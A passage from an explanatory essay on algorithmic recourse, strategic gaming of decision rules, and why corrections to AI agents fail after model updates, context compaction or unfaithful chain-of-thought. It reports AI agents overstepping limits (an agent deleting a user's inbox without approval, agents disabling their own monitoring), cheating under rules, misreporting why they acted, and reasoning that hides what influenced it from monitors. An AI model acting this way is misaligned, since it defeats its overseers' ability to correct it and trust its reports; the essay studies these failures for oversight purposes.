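where $R$ is how much worse the advice does against the most damaging update than the best robust advice would, and $C$ is how much worse it does under the predicted model than the best advice for that model. If the lender expects to relax its threshold to −7, a $\beta$ of 0 trusts the prediction completely and tells the applicant to repay $1,250. A $\beta$ of 1 ignores it and recommends $2,250. Values in between hedge. The applicant still bears the risk, because if he repays $1,250 and the lender turns out stricter than it predicted, he doesn't get the loan.

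### Who should carry the burden of an update

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well but make different predictions for particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the current model's. *ElliCE* (2026) approximates this set with an ellipsoid, a simple geometric shape, and recommends only changes that would get the applicant approved by every model inside it. It therefore doesn't guard against updates that no lender would make because they would perform badly.

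Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) that robust advice, which is meant to keep working if the model changes, pushes people to behave like the majority. Suppose most of a lender's reliable borrowers have salaried jobs. A model that refused such people would make many mistakes, so nearly every accurate model approves them. The lender has seen few self-employed borrowers, so equally accurate models can give them different decisions. Advice that has to work under all these models will therefore steer a self-employed applicant towards a salaried job, even if she could become a reliable borrower without one.

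Ganesh and colleagues prove a version of this for models flexible enough to fit any pattern in their training data. They also tested three robust methods, including ROAR and ElliCE, on 39 data sets. In most of them, settings that kept more advice working after an update also produced larger gaps between demographic groups in how hard it was to get approved. Some settings widened the gaps further even when nearly all the advice already kept working.

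Their proposal starts from an assumption hidden in ROAR and its successors, which is that the lender may switch to any model in the set and the applicant has to be ready for all of them. But developers usually train several candidates before choosing one, and they could choose a candidate that honours earlier advice. If a randomly chosen model would approve the applicant with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent candidates approves him is

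$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With three candidates, an applicant's chance rises from 50 per cent to 87.5 per cent, but an applicant who started at 5 per cent reaches only about 14 per cent. Ganesh and colleagues consider this pattern desirable because it helps borderline applicants most and doesn't push a lender to approve people who are very unlikely to repay.

The formula covers one applicant at a time, but a lender has to choose one model for everybody. In the simulations, the lender therefore chose from 10 or 100 candidate models the one that kept the most recommendations valid. This preserved more advice without increasing unfairness, but some applicants' recommendations still stopped working. The promise also applies only at the lender that makes it, whereas robust advice may help an applicant at other lenders.

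The problem is harder when the update isn't a choice among equally good models. If the lender raises its threshold because more borrowers are defaulting, honouring old advice means making loans it now expects to lose money on. It seems fairer for the lender to accept that loss for a fixed period than for the applicant to lose his savings, since the lender gave the advice and controls the update. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, design advice to stay valid for such a period, even when other applicants follow it too.

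### When people follow advice imperfectly

An applicant who repays $1,700 instead of the recommended $1,750 scores −6.1, and the lender refuses him. Advice to make the smallest sufficient change usually puts people exactly on the threshold, leaving no room for such a shortfall.

Plans with more steps are more likely to fail. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) models recourse as a sequence of actions, each of which a person may carry out inexactly, so uncertainty grows with each step. If a plan has five steps and a person completes each correctly nine times out of ten, the plan succeeds only 59 per cent of the time. Ceccon and colleagues also simulate applicants giving up, which becomes more likely with each rejection and with the size of the change. A safety margin, such as advising a repayment of $2,000, protects against small shortfalls, but it makes the change larger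 and may lead more people to give up.

### Making a correction to an agent last

The manager of the kitchen-goods shop has similar problems when she corrects her agent. Suppose she adds the rule "Do not refund purchases more than 30 days old without staff approval", and it works when she tries it on 50 past complaints. It may still fail when a customer words a request differently, when the shop moves to a new version of the underlying model, or when a conversation gets very long.

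Her original requirement was that the agent should handle nearly all complaints acceptably after the change. A lasting correction has to meet a stricter one:

$$\Pr_{c \sim D}\big[B_{v,t}(\theta_a, c) \text{ is acceptable}\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } v \in V,\; t \le T$$

As before, $\theta_a$ is the agent's setup after the change, $c$ is a complaint, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of mistakes the shop will tolerate. The new symbols are $v$, the version of the model, and $t$, how far into a session the complaint arrives. The range of complaints $D$ should include different wordings of the same request. As with ROAR, the manager wants a change that works in the worst case, but she can't test it on model versions that don't exist yet.

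Fokkema and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to written instructions, because there is no obvious way to measure a small step between two of them. Even so, a customer who writes "I want a refund" may trigger the rule, while one who asks the shop to "make this right" may not. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a finding by Dong and colleagues that GPT-4o followed instructions less accurately when researchers paraphrased the prompts. The manager should therefore test several wordings of each complaint, including some that never mention a refund.

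### Corrections that break when the model changes

Xu and Wu measured how results on individual prompts change when a company upgrades its model and changes nothing else. In July and August 2026, they gave 900 test items to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered each item 50 times, because a single different answer could be chance. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. When they randomly shuffled the answers between models, this procedure almost never found a change, so the changes they report are very unlikely to be noise.

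The 300 items on following instructions are the most relevant to an overseer. A company that looked only at the average scores on these items would have missed most of the changes between models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose by 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 8.3 per cent of the prompts. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points, with the newer model doing reliably worse on 13.3 per cent of the prompts and reliably better on 6.7 per cent.

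Such losses matter more for some corrections than for others. Nearly all of the 3.9-point drop disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored surface differences in formatting. A customer may not notice that a reply has the wrong format, but the error would affect a payment system that checks for the exact words "NEEDS APPROVAL".

Detailed instructions may be more vulnerable to model updates than simple ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested six families of models on judging whether documents answer a search query. In nearly all of them, a prompt with a detailed rubric lost more correct judgements after an update than a plainer prompt did. This compares only two prompts, which may differ in other ways, but it is a warning to managers who fix each new error by adding another rule. Reverting to the old version after a successful upgrade could also break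 more cases than the upgrade had.

It would help if an overseer could tell in advance which corrections will fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that none of the warning signs it tested, such as low confidence in the new model's answers, worked across all types of task. For now, the manager has to keep her old test cases and rerun them.

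She may have no choice about upgrading, because suppliers retire their old models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications coped. Human coders checked which of the changes programmers made after a shutdown were genuine moves to a new model. Between 19 and 63 per cent of the confirmed moves, depending on the supplier, described something broken. In 8 per cent of confirmed moves, the application had failed silently. For example, one program for recognising dog breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every time. These failures mostly come from calling a model that no longer exists, not from a new model ignoring an instruction, but they show that a fault can go unnoticed for weeks, as it did in one application's AI analysis.

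*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio handles model upgrades. It runs a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until every task passes. It then checks the existing workload for new failures and adds those to the tests. The first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

The customer has to do all of that work, much as robust recourse puts the burden on the loan applicant. A model supplier could apply Ganesh and colleagues' idea by collecting its customers' test cases and choosing, among equally good candidate versions, the one that preserves the most corrections. The supplier would face the same difficulty as the lender on a larger scale, because one model has to serve thousands of companies whose corrections may conflict.

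### Corrections that disappear during a long session

A correction can also fail without any change of model. In February, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that an AI agent built with OpenClaw software had deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to delete and wait for approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

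Compaction lets a session continue despite the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. When a session approaches the limit, the software has a model summarise it, discards the original, and continues from the summary. Anything the summary leaves out is gone unless the agent can find it elsewhere.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation in 100 sessions with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted user told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in two of those, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30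 to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added instructions like this one to long conversations and found that, on average, only 17 per cent survived compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, report that 81 per cent of 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions survived. The results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and, in the main test, gave each instruction only once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of often unrelated material. Salle and colleagues counted everything users had asked for, including descriptions of the program they wanted.

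Those descriptions survived compaction far better than limits did. Compaction lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 35.9 per cent of those about how to work, and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a prohibition. It can also work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

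Repeated compaction makes this worse. In a task where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73, although the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. For the two models with the largest capacity, task scores barely depended on how early compaction began, so an overseer who tracked only scores would not notice the lost rules. Agents began cheating in these tests before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain why they cheated.

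A model can also become less likely to follow a prohibition that is still in the conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of Mistral Large 3, which was told to include an incident number in its answers and to avoid bullet points. At turn 13 of an ordinary debugging session, it included the number every time but used bullet points in 63 per cent of its answers. Three of the four models with detailed results showed this difference between requirements and prohibitions. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, did not.

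This is a problem for the manager, because her new rule is a prohibition. She could turn it into a required step, such as "Before any refund, write the age of the purchase in the log". The system might keep following that more reliably as the conversation grows, but compaction could still remove it, since Salle and colleagues found that compaction lost instructions about how to work almost as often as prohibitions.

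A better remedy is to keep the rule outside the conversation. Wang and colleagues built a tool that collects a user's standing instructions separately and attaches them to every summary. It preserved more than 90 per cent of the instructions, and in later tests models made the required choice at least 93 per cent of the time. The remaining failures may still be too many for a shop that pays out money. The manager could instead build a hold on late refunds into the payment system. The hold would still work after rewording, upgrades or compaction, provided the agent can't change the purchase date or pay by another route. Like the applicant who repays $2,250 to be safe, the shop would bear this expense even if the agent would have followed the rule anyway.

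## How advice on changing a decision invites gaming

Sometimes a lender has to update its model because applicants followed its advice. In the loan example, the applicant could get approved by opening a savings account and closing one credit card. The lender's model would approve him even if he put only one dollar in the account, although he would be hardly more likely to repay the loan. This is gaming, which means changing the measured result without changing what the measure stands for. Improvement means changing the result by changing what the measure stands for. For example, repaying debt out of his wages would leave the applicant better able to afford a new loan.

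*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that the same change can be gaming or improvement, depending on how a person brings it about. If the applicant repays the $1,750 with money borrowed from his brother, the lender sees the same fall in debt as if he had used his own money, but the applicant still owes as much as before.

### When people know the rule

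*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents who knew about it could fill the attic with books nobody reads. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

The researchers describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule $f$, which returns $+1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. Contestant starts with features $x$ and can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$. Contestant therefore chooses

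$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y} \; f(y) - c(x, y)$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants the decision after the change, $f(\Delta(x))$, to be correct for the original features, $x$.

Suppose that children from homes with at least 100 books do well, that other children don't, and that each extra book costs parents 0.05. Parents will buy up to 39 books to get a child into a school. If the school requires 100 books, it also admits children whose parents started with as few as 61. If it requires 139, a family with 100 books will buy the other 39, but a family with 99 would need 40 and won't buy them, so the school admits all the children who will do well and no others.

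For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule. On data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. But their model assumes that changing the features never changes the true outcome, so it treats parents who leave the new books in the attic the same as parents who read them to their children. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) relaxes this assumption.

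### Telling gaming from improvement

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses a causal model to make that distinction. Its example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing teaches people to program, applicants who respond to the rule become better programmers. But if good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't improve anyone's skill. The correlation between contributing and skill could be the same in both cases.

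Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average true outcome after people respond to a rule, minus the average before. A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses only a sign of skill. For example, passing a supervised exam doesn't make anyone knowledgeable, but studying may be the easiest way to pass. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that reward improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause which, so institutions can't avoid the causal question by choosing a better formula.

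### Three kinds of advice

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to advice in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. In their example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. The model has learned that suitable applicants often have either a master's degree in software engineering or a busy profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for the degree teaches people to program. A busy profile results from being able to program, and tools can fill one with automatic daily commits (recorded changes to code).

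The researchers compare three methods that each look for the easiest change for the applicant to make. In the table, $\hat{L} = 1$ means the model accepts the applicant and $L = 1$ means the applicant is qualified. The superscript $p$ marks values after the applicant has acted, $do(a)$ means carrying out action $a$, and $t_r$ is the required probability of success.

| Method | Condition that the change must meet | Likely advice |
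|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | $\hat{L}(x') = 1$: the model accepts the new features | Make more commits |
| Causal recourse | $P(\hat{L}(X^p) = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t_r$: the model probably accepts the applicant, allowing for the action's effects on other features | Make more commits |
| Improvement-focused recourse | $P(L^p = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t_r$: the applicant is probably qualified afterwards | Get a degree |

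Causal recourse uses a causal model only to predict what the company's model will decide. Making commits takes less effort than earning a degree, so causal recourse can recommend gaming that model, just as a plain counterfactual can.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) introduced improvement-focused recourse and compared it with the other two methods in a simulated hiring problem like this one. The other two recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, and almost none of the applicants who followed that advice became qualified. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or work experience, which took more effort but made applicants suitable for the job.

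An accurate model should then recognise the improvement. If an action makes an applicant qualified with probability $\gamma$, and the company accepts anyone whose estimated probability of being qualified exceeds $t$, the chance of acceptance is at least

$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, the guaranteed figure is 90 per cent. The guarantee holds only if the model's predictions remain accurate, on average, after people act. A company could also promise to honour advice about commits, but it would then have to keep inviting people it knows are probably unqualified.

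### How advice can defeat itself

Advice is performative if it changes the data the company will use to train its next model. Suppose 100 applicants have busy profiles and 80 of them are good programmers. The company invites anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be a good programmer, so it invites all 100. It tells 150 rejected applicants, 15 of whom are good programmers, to make more commits.

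1. All 150 install a tool that makes commits for them.
2. They reapply, and the company interviews them.
3. The company adds the results to its data. Of the 250 people with busy profiles, 95 are good programmers, which is 38 per cent.
4. The company refits its model, and a busy profile is no longer enough for an interview.
5. The next applicant who follows the old advice gets a rejection. So does a good programmer whose busy profile is genuine.

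If the 150 had earned degrees instead, and 80 per cent of them had become good programmers, they would have matched the earlier graduates. The refitted model would then still accept people with degrees.

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the refitted model accepts everyone the old model would have accepted, however many people followed the advice. They prove that advice is valid if a company that already knows an applicant's new features would learn nothing more about whether the applicant is qualified by finding out what advice they followed. Advice to make commits doesn't meet this condition. An applicant with a busy profile has an 80 per cent chance of being a good programmer if the profile is genuine, but only a 10 per cent chance if they were following the advice.

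If no hidden factor affects several features at once, advice can fail the test only if it recommends changing a consequence of the true outcome, such as the GitHub profile, or if such a consequence influences who receives advice or what the advice is.

Even advice to get a degree can fail. König and colleagues give an example in which qualification depends mostly on how well people work on their own, which the company can't observe. Among applicants without a degree, the company accepts those with busy profiles, who are qualified, and rejects the rest. It accepts all graduates, 55 per cent of whom are qualified. The rejected applicants tend to work less well on their own, so only about 18 per cent of them are qualified after getting a degree, but on paper they look like the other graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the company's refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

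Advice to change only causes is safe if either of two further assumptions holds. One is that the hidden influences are new each time, like a patient's mood on the day of an examination. The other is that they combine with the known features in a simple way, such as by addition, so that an applicant's new features are as informative about the hidden influences as the old ones were.

König and colleagues also ran simulations with five kinds of causal relationship and with a model of university grades fitted to real data. They refitted each decision model on data that included people who had followed the advice. In the university setting, the acceptance rate for people who followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80 per cent. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance rates didn't change in any setting. The researchers deliberately made consequences easier to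 change than causes, so the tests show how badly the other methods can fail but not how often they would.

Improvement-focused recourse requires a full causal model or at least a correct diagram of causes, and companies rarely have either. A company may also be unable to define "qualified" exactly. Even without a full diagram, it can avoid some obviously bad advice, such as telling people to open an empty savings account.

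Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, also assume a known causal diagram, but they design the model and the advice together. If the model scores people using weights $w$, the recommended action is

$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x w$$

Here $C$ describes how hard each feature is to change, $G_x$ how a change in one feature affects others, and $\kappa$ how large the recommended actions are overall. Changing the weights changes what people do, which in turn changes which weights predict best. The researchers therefore look for stable weights, which would stay the same if the model were retrained on people's responses.

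They report that taking causes into account reduces the incentive to game. In simulations on two credit data sets, stable models outperformed an ordinary model by a wider margin as people responded more strongly. A model completely retrained in each round always settled on Taiwanese credit card data, but never settled on partly synthetic loan data when responses were strong. A lender that keeps retraining therefore can't assume its advice will eventually stop changing. The responses in these simulations were calculated, and real applicants may react differently.

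### When real improvement lowers accuracy

Advice can make a lender's decisions less accurate even if nobody games them. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* attributes this loss of accuracy to advice that takes people only as far as the decision threshold (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023).

Suppose a lender rejects 100 people and is wrong about 10 of them, who would have repaid. The lender then tells all 100 how to reach its threshold, where a borrower is as likely to default as to repay. If everyone follows the advice and truly improves to that level, the lender approves all 100 and 50 of them default, so it is now wrong about 50 people instead of 10.

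Fokkema and colleagues prove that the overall error rate rises whenever the original model is as accurate as possible and some rejected people follow advice on changing the decision. In one example, it rises from about 10 per cent to 31 per cent if people improve, and to 50 per cent if they game. Error also rose in most of their experiments on real data, but with one combination of model and recourse method on census data, it fell from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. The researchers could not observe how people would have turned out after changing, so they used another model to estimate this.

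The error rate is a narrow measure of harm. In the example of 100 people, 40 more can repay a loan than before, but the error rate doesn't count this in the lender's favour. The other 50 have defaulted on loans they wouldn't otherwise have received. Advice that aims well beyond the threshold would avoid many of these defaults. Improvement-focused recourse can give such advice by requiring, say, a 95 per cent chance of repayment, but fewer people may manage such a large change.

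The lender could also raise its threshold because it expects applicants to follow the advice, so that the same people get loans as would have without it. If those people are gaming, they do extra work and gain nothing from it. If they improve, defaults fall, but some people must reduce their risk to get a loan they could previously have had without changing anything.

### What defences cost honest people

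The school that raised its requirement to 139 books admitted the right children, but a family with 100 books had to buy 39 more to get an already qualified child admitted. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost to qualified people of being accepted the social burden. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, an institution that becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming also increases this burden.

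The burden can fall more heavily on some groups than others. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When a lender raises its threshold, creditworthy Black applicants therefore have to do more on average to qualify than creditworthy white applicants, even if raising a score by one point takes everyone the same effort. Milli and colleagues suggest that institutions should accept some gaming to lower the burden.

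Keeping the decision rule secret takes away recourse, since applicants can't tell what to change, and it doesn't reliably stop gaming. For example, a public campaign in Germany collected people's data to try to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021, *Strategic Classification in the Dark*).

Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan records from the online lender Prosper to simulate applicants who guess a lender's rule from its decisions about other people. The simulated lender had adjusted its rule to withstand gaming by applicants who knew it. Keeping the rule secret lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen thousands. When applicants had seen few decisions, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have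 approved if the rule had been public. One simulated applicant already met the requirements, but the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew. She guessed the rule wrongly, changed her application and was refused.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment on disclosure with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones, and they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When the researchers revealed the rule behind the guesses, the performance of ordinary models fell by an average of 23 per cent. Other models allowed for how easily people could fake each kind of behaviour; sending more text messages, for instance, was easier than receiving more calls. The performance of these models fell by about 8 per cent.

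The two studies are compatible. Ghalme's lender expected applicants to know how to meet its stricter standard, so secrecy caused some qualified people to miss it. The ordinary models in Kenya did not account for gaming, so disclosure hurt their performance. A company that wants to explain its decisions should therefore first make them depend less on things that are easy to fake.

### Customers who learn the winning words

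An AI agent that deals with the public has the same problem. Suppose the shop's refund agent starts explaining its decisions and tells a customer that she got her money back because she reported a risk of electric shock. She posts this online, and soon the shop receives 200 late requests a week that mention electric shock. The agent pays them all. Some faulty kettles do give people shocks, so mentioning electric shock used to be a useful sign of a fault, much as a busy GitHub profile was a sign of skill, but now it is a very weak one.

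The manager sees the phrase in every trace and tells the agent not to give refunds for electric shocks. The following week, no refund mentions a shock, and she concludes that the correction has worked. But a woman whose kettle did give her a shock is refused a refund, and other customers have started to write about burns. The agent still pays 200 late requests a week because it is scored on how quickly it closes complaints, and a frightened customer is unlikely to accept a refusal.

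The agent's explanation may have been accurate, and the agent might not have issued the refund without those words. (An agent's training can also shape its explanations, but that is a separate problem.) But many other phrases would have had the same effect. The manager could have discovered this by rerunning some complaints with "burn" in place of "shock". She should also have counted all refunds that broke the policy, whatever words the customers used.

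| Correction | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban refunds for "electric shock" | The agent's response to one phrase | Customers use other words |
| Tell the agent to ignore angry language | The agent's response to one tone | Customers describe calm but urgent emergencies |
| Make the payment system hold late refunds for staff | What the agent can pay on its own | The agent hands out vouchers instead |
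| Require customers to return faulty goods before payment | The evidence needed for an exception | Some customers damage a working kettle |
| Count refunds outside the policy as failures and retrain | The agent's reason for paying | Customers lie about facts that the agent can't check |

Customers can succeed by lying because the agent pays without evidence. Requiring them to return the kettle addresses that problem, and changing the score addresses the agent's reason for accepting such claims. The shop probably needs both changes, because a well-trained agent can still accept a false story, and an agent that asks for evidence only because a rule requires it may look for a way around the rule. Banning a phrase or discounting a tone addresses neither cause. Holding late refunds for staff to review doesn't either, but it limits the losses while the shop works on the causes.

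These defences also burden honest customers, who must pack up a leaking kettle and wait for their money. The shop can reduce that burden by paying for postage and asking for returns only when a request is late.

The shop also has to decide what to tell customers. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) recommends full explanations for people who audit a model, and advice limited to real improvements for people who want a different decision. The manager needs to know that frightening words influence her agent. Customers need to know that the shop makes exceptions for faulty goods and how to send a kettle back. The shop can safely publish this advice, because a customer who follows it supplies the evidence the shop needs.

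König and colleagues would also give the full explanation to anyone who asks for it to contest a decision. If the polite customer whom the agent refused on day 40 has a faulty kettle and learns that alarming messages get results, he could write a second, more dramatic message. That would be gaming, since his wording has no effect on the kettle, but it would get him the exception the shop offers. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a rule. A full explanation would give him a better option. He could complain that the agent treats polite customers worse, and the manager could then correct the agent for all of them.

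## When an agent's account of itself misleads the person correcting it

The manager of the kitchen-goods shop could also ask her agent why it pays late refunds. An agent built on a language model will answer in fluent sentences, and a person who can't inspect the model's training or weights often has little other evidence.

Suppose she asks about the kettle from day 47, and the agent replies that it misread the purchase date. The trace seems to support this, since the agent did open the order before it paid. She pays a programmer for two days' work to spell out every date in the shop's records. The following week, the agent pays as many late refunds as before. This agent pays whatever the date is, because its score rewards speed.

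The same reply would have been true at the other shop, where the agent did misread a date. At the manager's shop, it made a wrong goal look like a simple error. She lost two days' wages and would have lost more if she had closed the matter without counting the next week's refunds.

The manager can check some of an agent's statements against its log. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). But a log shows only what an agent did, and she wants to know why it did it.

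### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. An agent can also explain itself afterwards, when someone asks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard, so nobody can directly compare either account with the true cause of the agent's behavior. Researchers therefore create a cause themselves and check whether the account mentions it.

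Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this in two steps:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question with and without an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They kept the cases where the cue made the model switch to B.
2. A second model read the reasoning in those cases and judged whether it described the cue's influence. Merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count.

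In one question, the model had to name the culture once known as the temple-mound builders. It correctly chose the Mississippian culture without the cue, but switched to the Hohokam when the cue was present. In one version of its reasoning, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it wrote only that the Hohokam built temple mounds. Someone who read only the second version would think the model had the archaeology wrong, and might try to correct it by supplying the right facts.

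DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the professor's influence in 59 per cent of such cases, compared with 7 per cent for a related model without reasoning training. R1 described the influence of other cues less often, including 25 per cent of the time when a black square marked the suggested answer. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model gave that reply as its reason for switching. These rates are probably slightly too low, because some switches happen by chance and the model is then correct not to mention the cue.

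Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

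The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The two figures for R1, 59 and 39 per cent, don't conflict, because they come from different cues and different judges. For the same reason, the manager couldn't use either figure to work out how often her own agent leaves out what influenced it.

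A more basic objection to the test is that looking for mentions of a hint is an imperfect way to measure faithfulness. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model may mention a hint while checking its final answer without having relied on it, and its reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint.

### Whether an explanation helps to predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this objection by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the score is

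$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the share of correct predictions from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error and scores 0.3. The 18 models' explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so they helped, but most of the errors remained.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one case, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. An overseer who believed the explanation might have rewritten the model's instructions about inaction, which would have left its different treatment of men and women in place.

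### Influences that arrive as a passing remark

A professor's opinion is a conspicuous cue, whereas a refund agent is more likely to be swayed by details that a customer mentions in passing. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested such details on seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5. For example, a user choosing between flights might remark that one airline has drawn criticism for its labour practices. When the detail changed the outcome, they had another model search the reasoning for signs of its influence. In three of the four tasks, they also tried instructions that a well-meaning developer might add to keep a model focused on relevant facts.

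| Task | Detail that changed the outcome | Influence visible in the reasoning | Visible after an instruction to focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | A remark about one option | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | An irrelevant fact, such as a poet being vegan | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | The position of the correct answers in earlier examples | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
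| Choosing a software library | A remark about one library | 93% | 57% |

These figures flatter the reasoning, because the researchers told the searching model exactly which detail to look for. The manager of a shop wouldn't know. (For the Claude models, on the other hand, it could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have hidden some mentions.)

The last column matters most to someone correcting an agent. In the everyday choices, the added instruction told models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing. The remark still changed their choices almost as often, but they almost never mentioned it in their reasoning. The same could happen if the manager told her agent to ignore angry language. If its traces no longer mentioned anger, she might think the instruction had worked, even though anger was still affecting who got refunds. Instead of relying on the traces, she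 should send the agent angry and calm versions of the same complaints and compare the number of refunds.

### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

An overseer can ask a model what would change its decision, which is more practical than asking for a reason. For example, a rejected loan applicant could ask the model which change would get him approved. This is recourse by self-report, and it would save the lender from searching for the answer.

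Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can identify what would have changed their answers. They asked seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each model then had to change the case so that it would have given the opposite answer. A change is valid if the model gives the opposite answer when it sees the new case in a fresh conversation, and minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. Each task had only two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, so the researchers could run each model on every case and find the smallest sufficient change.

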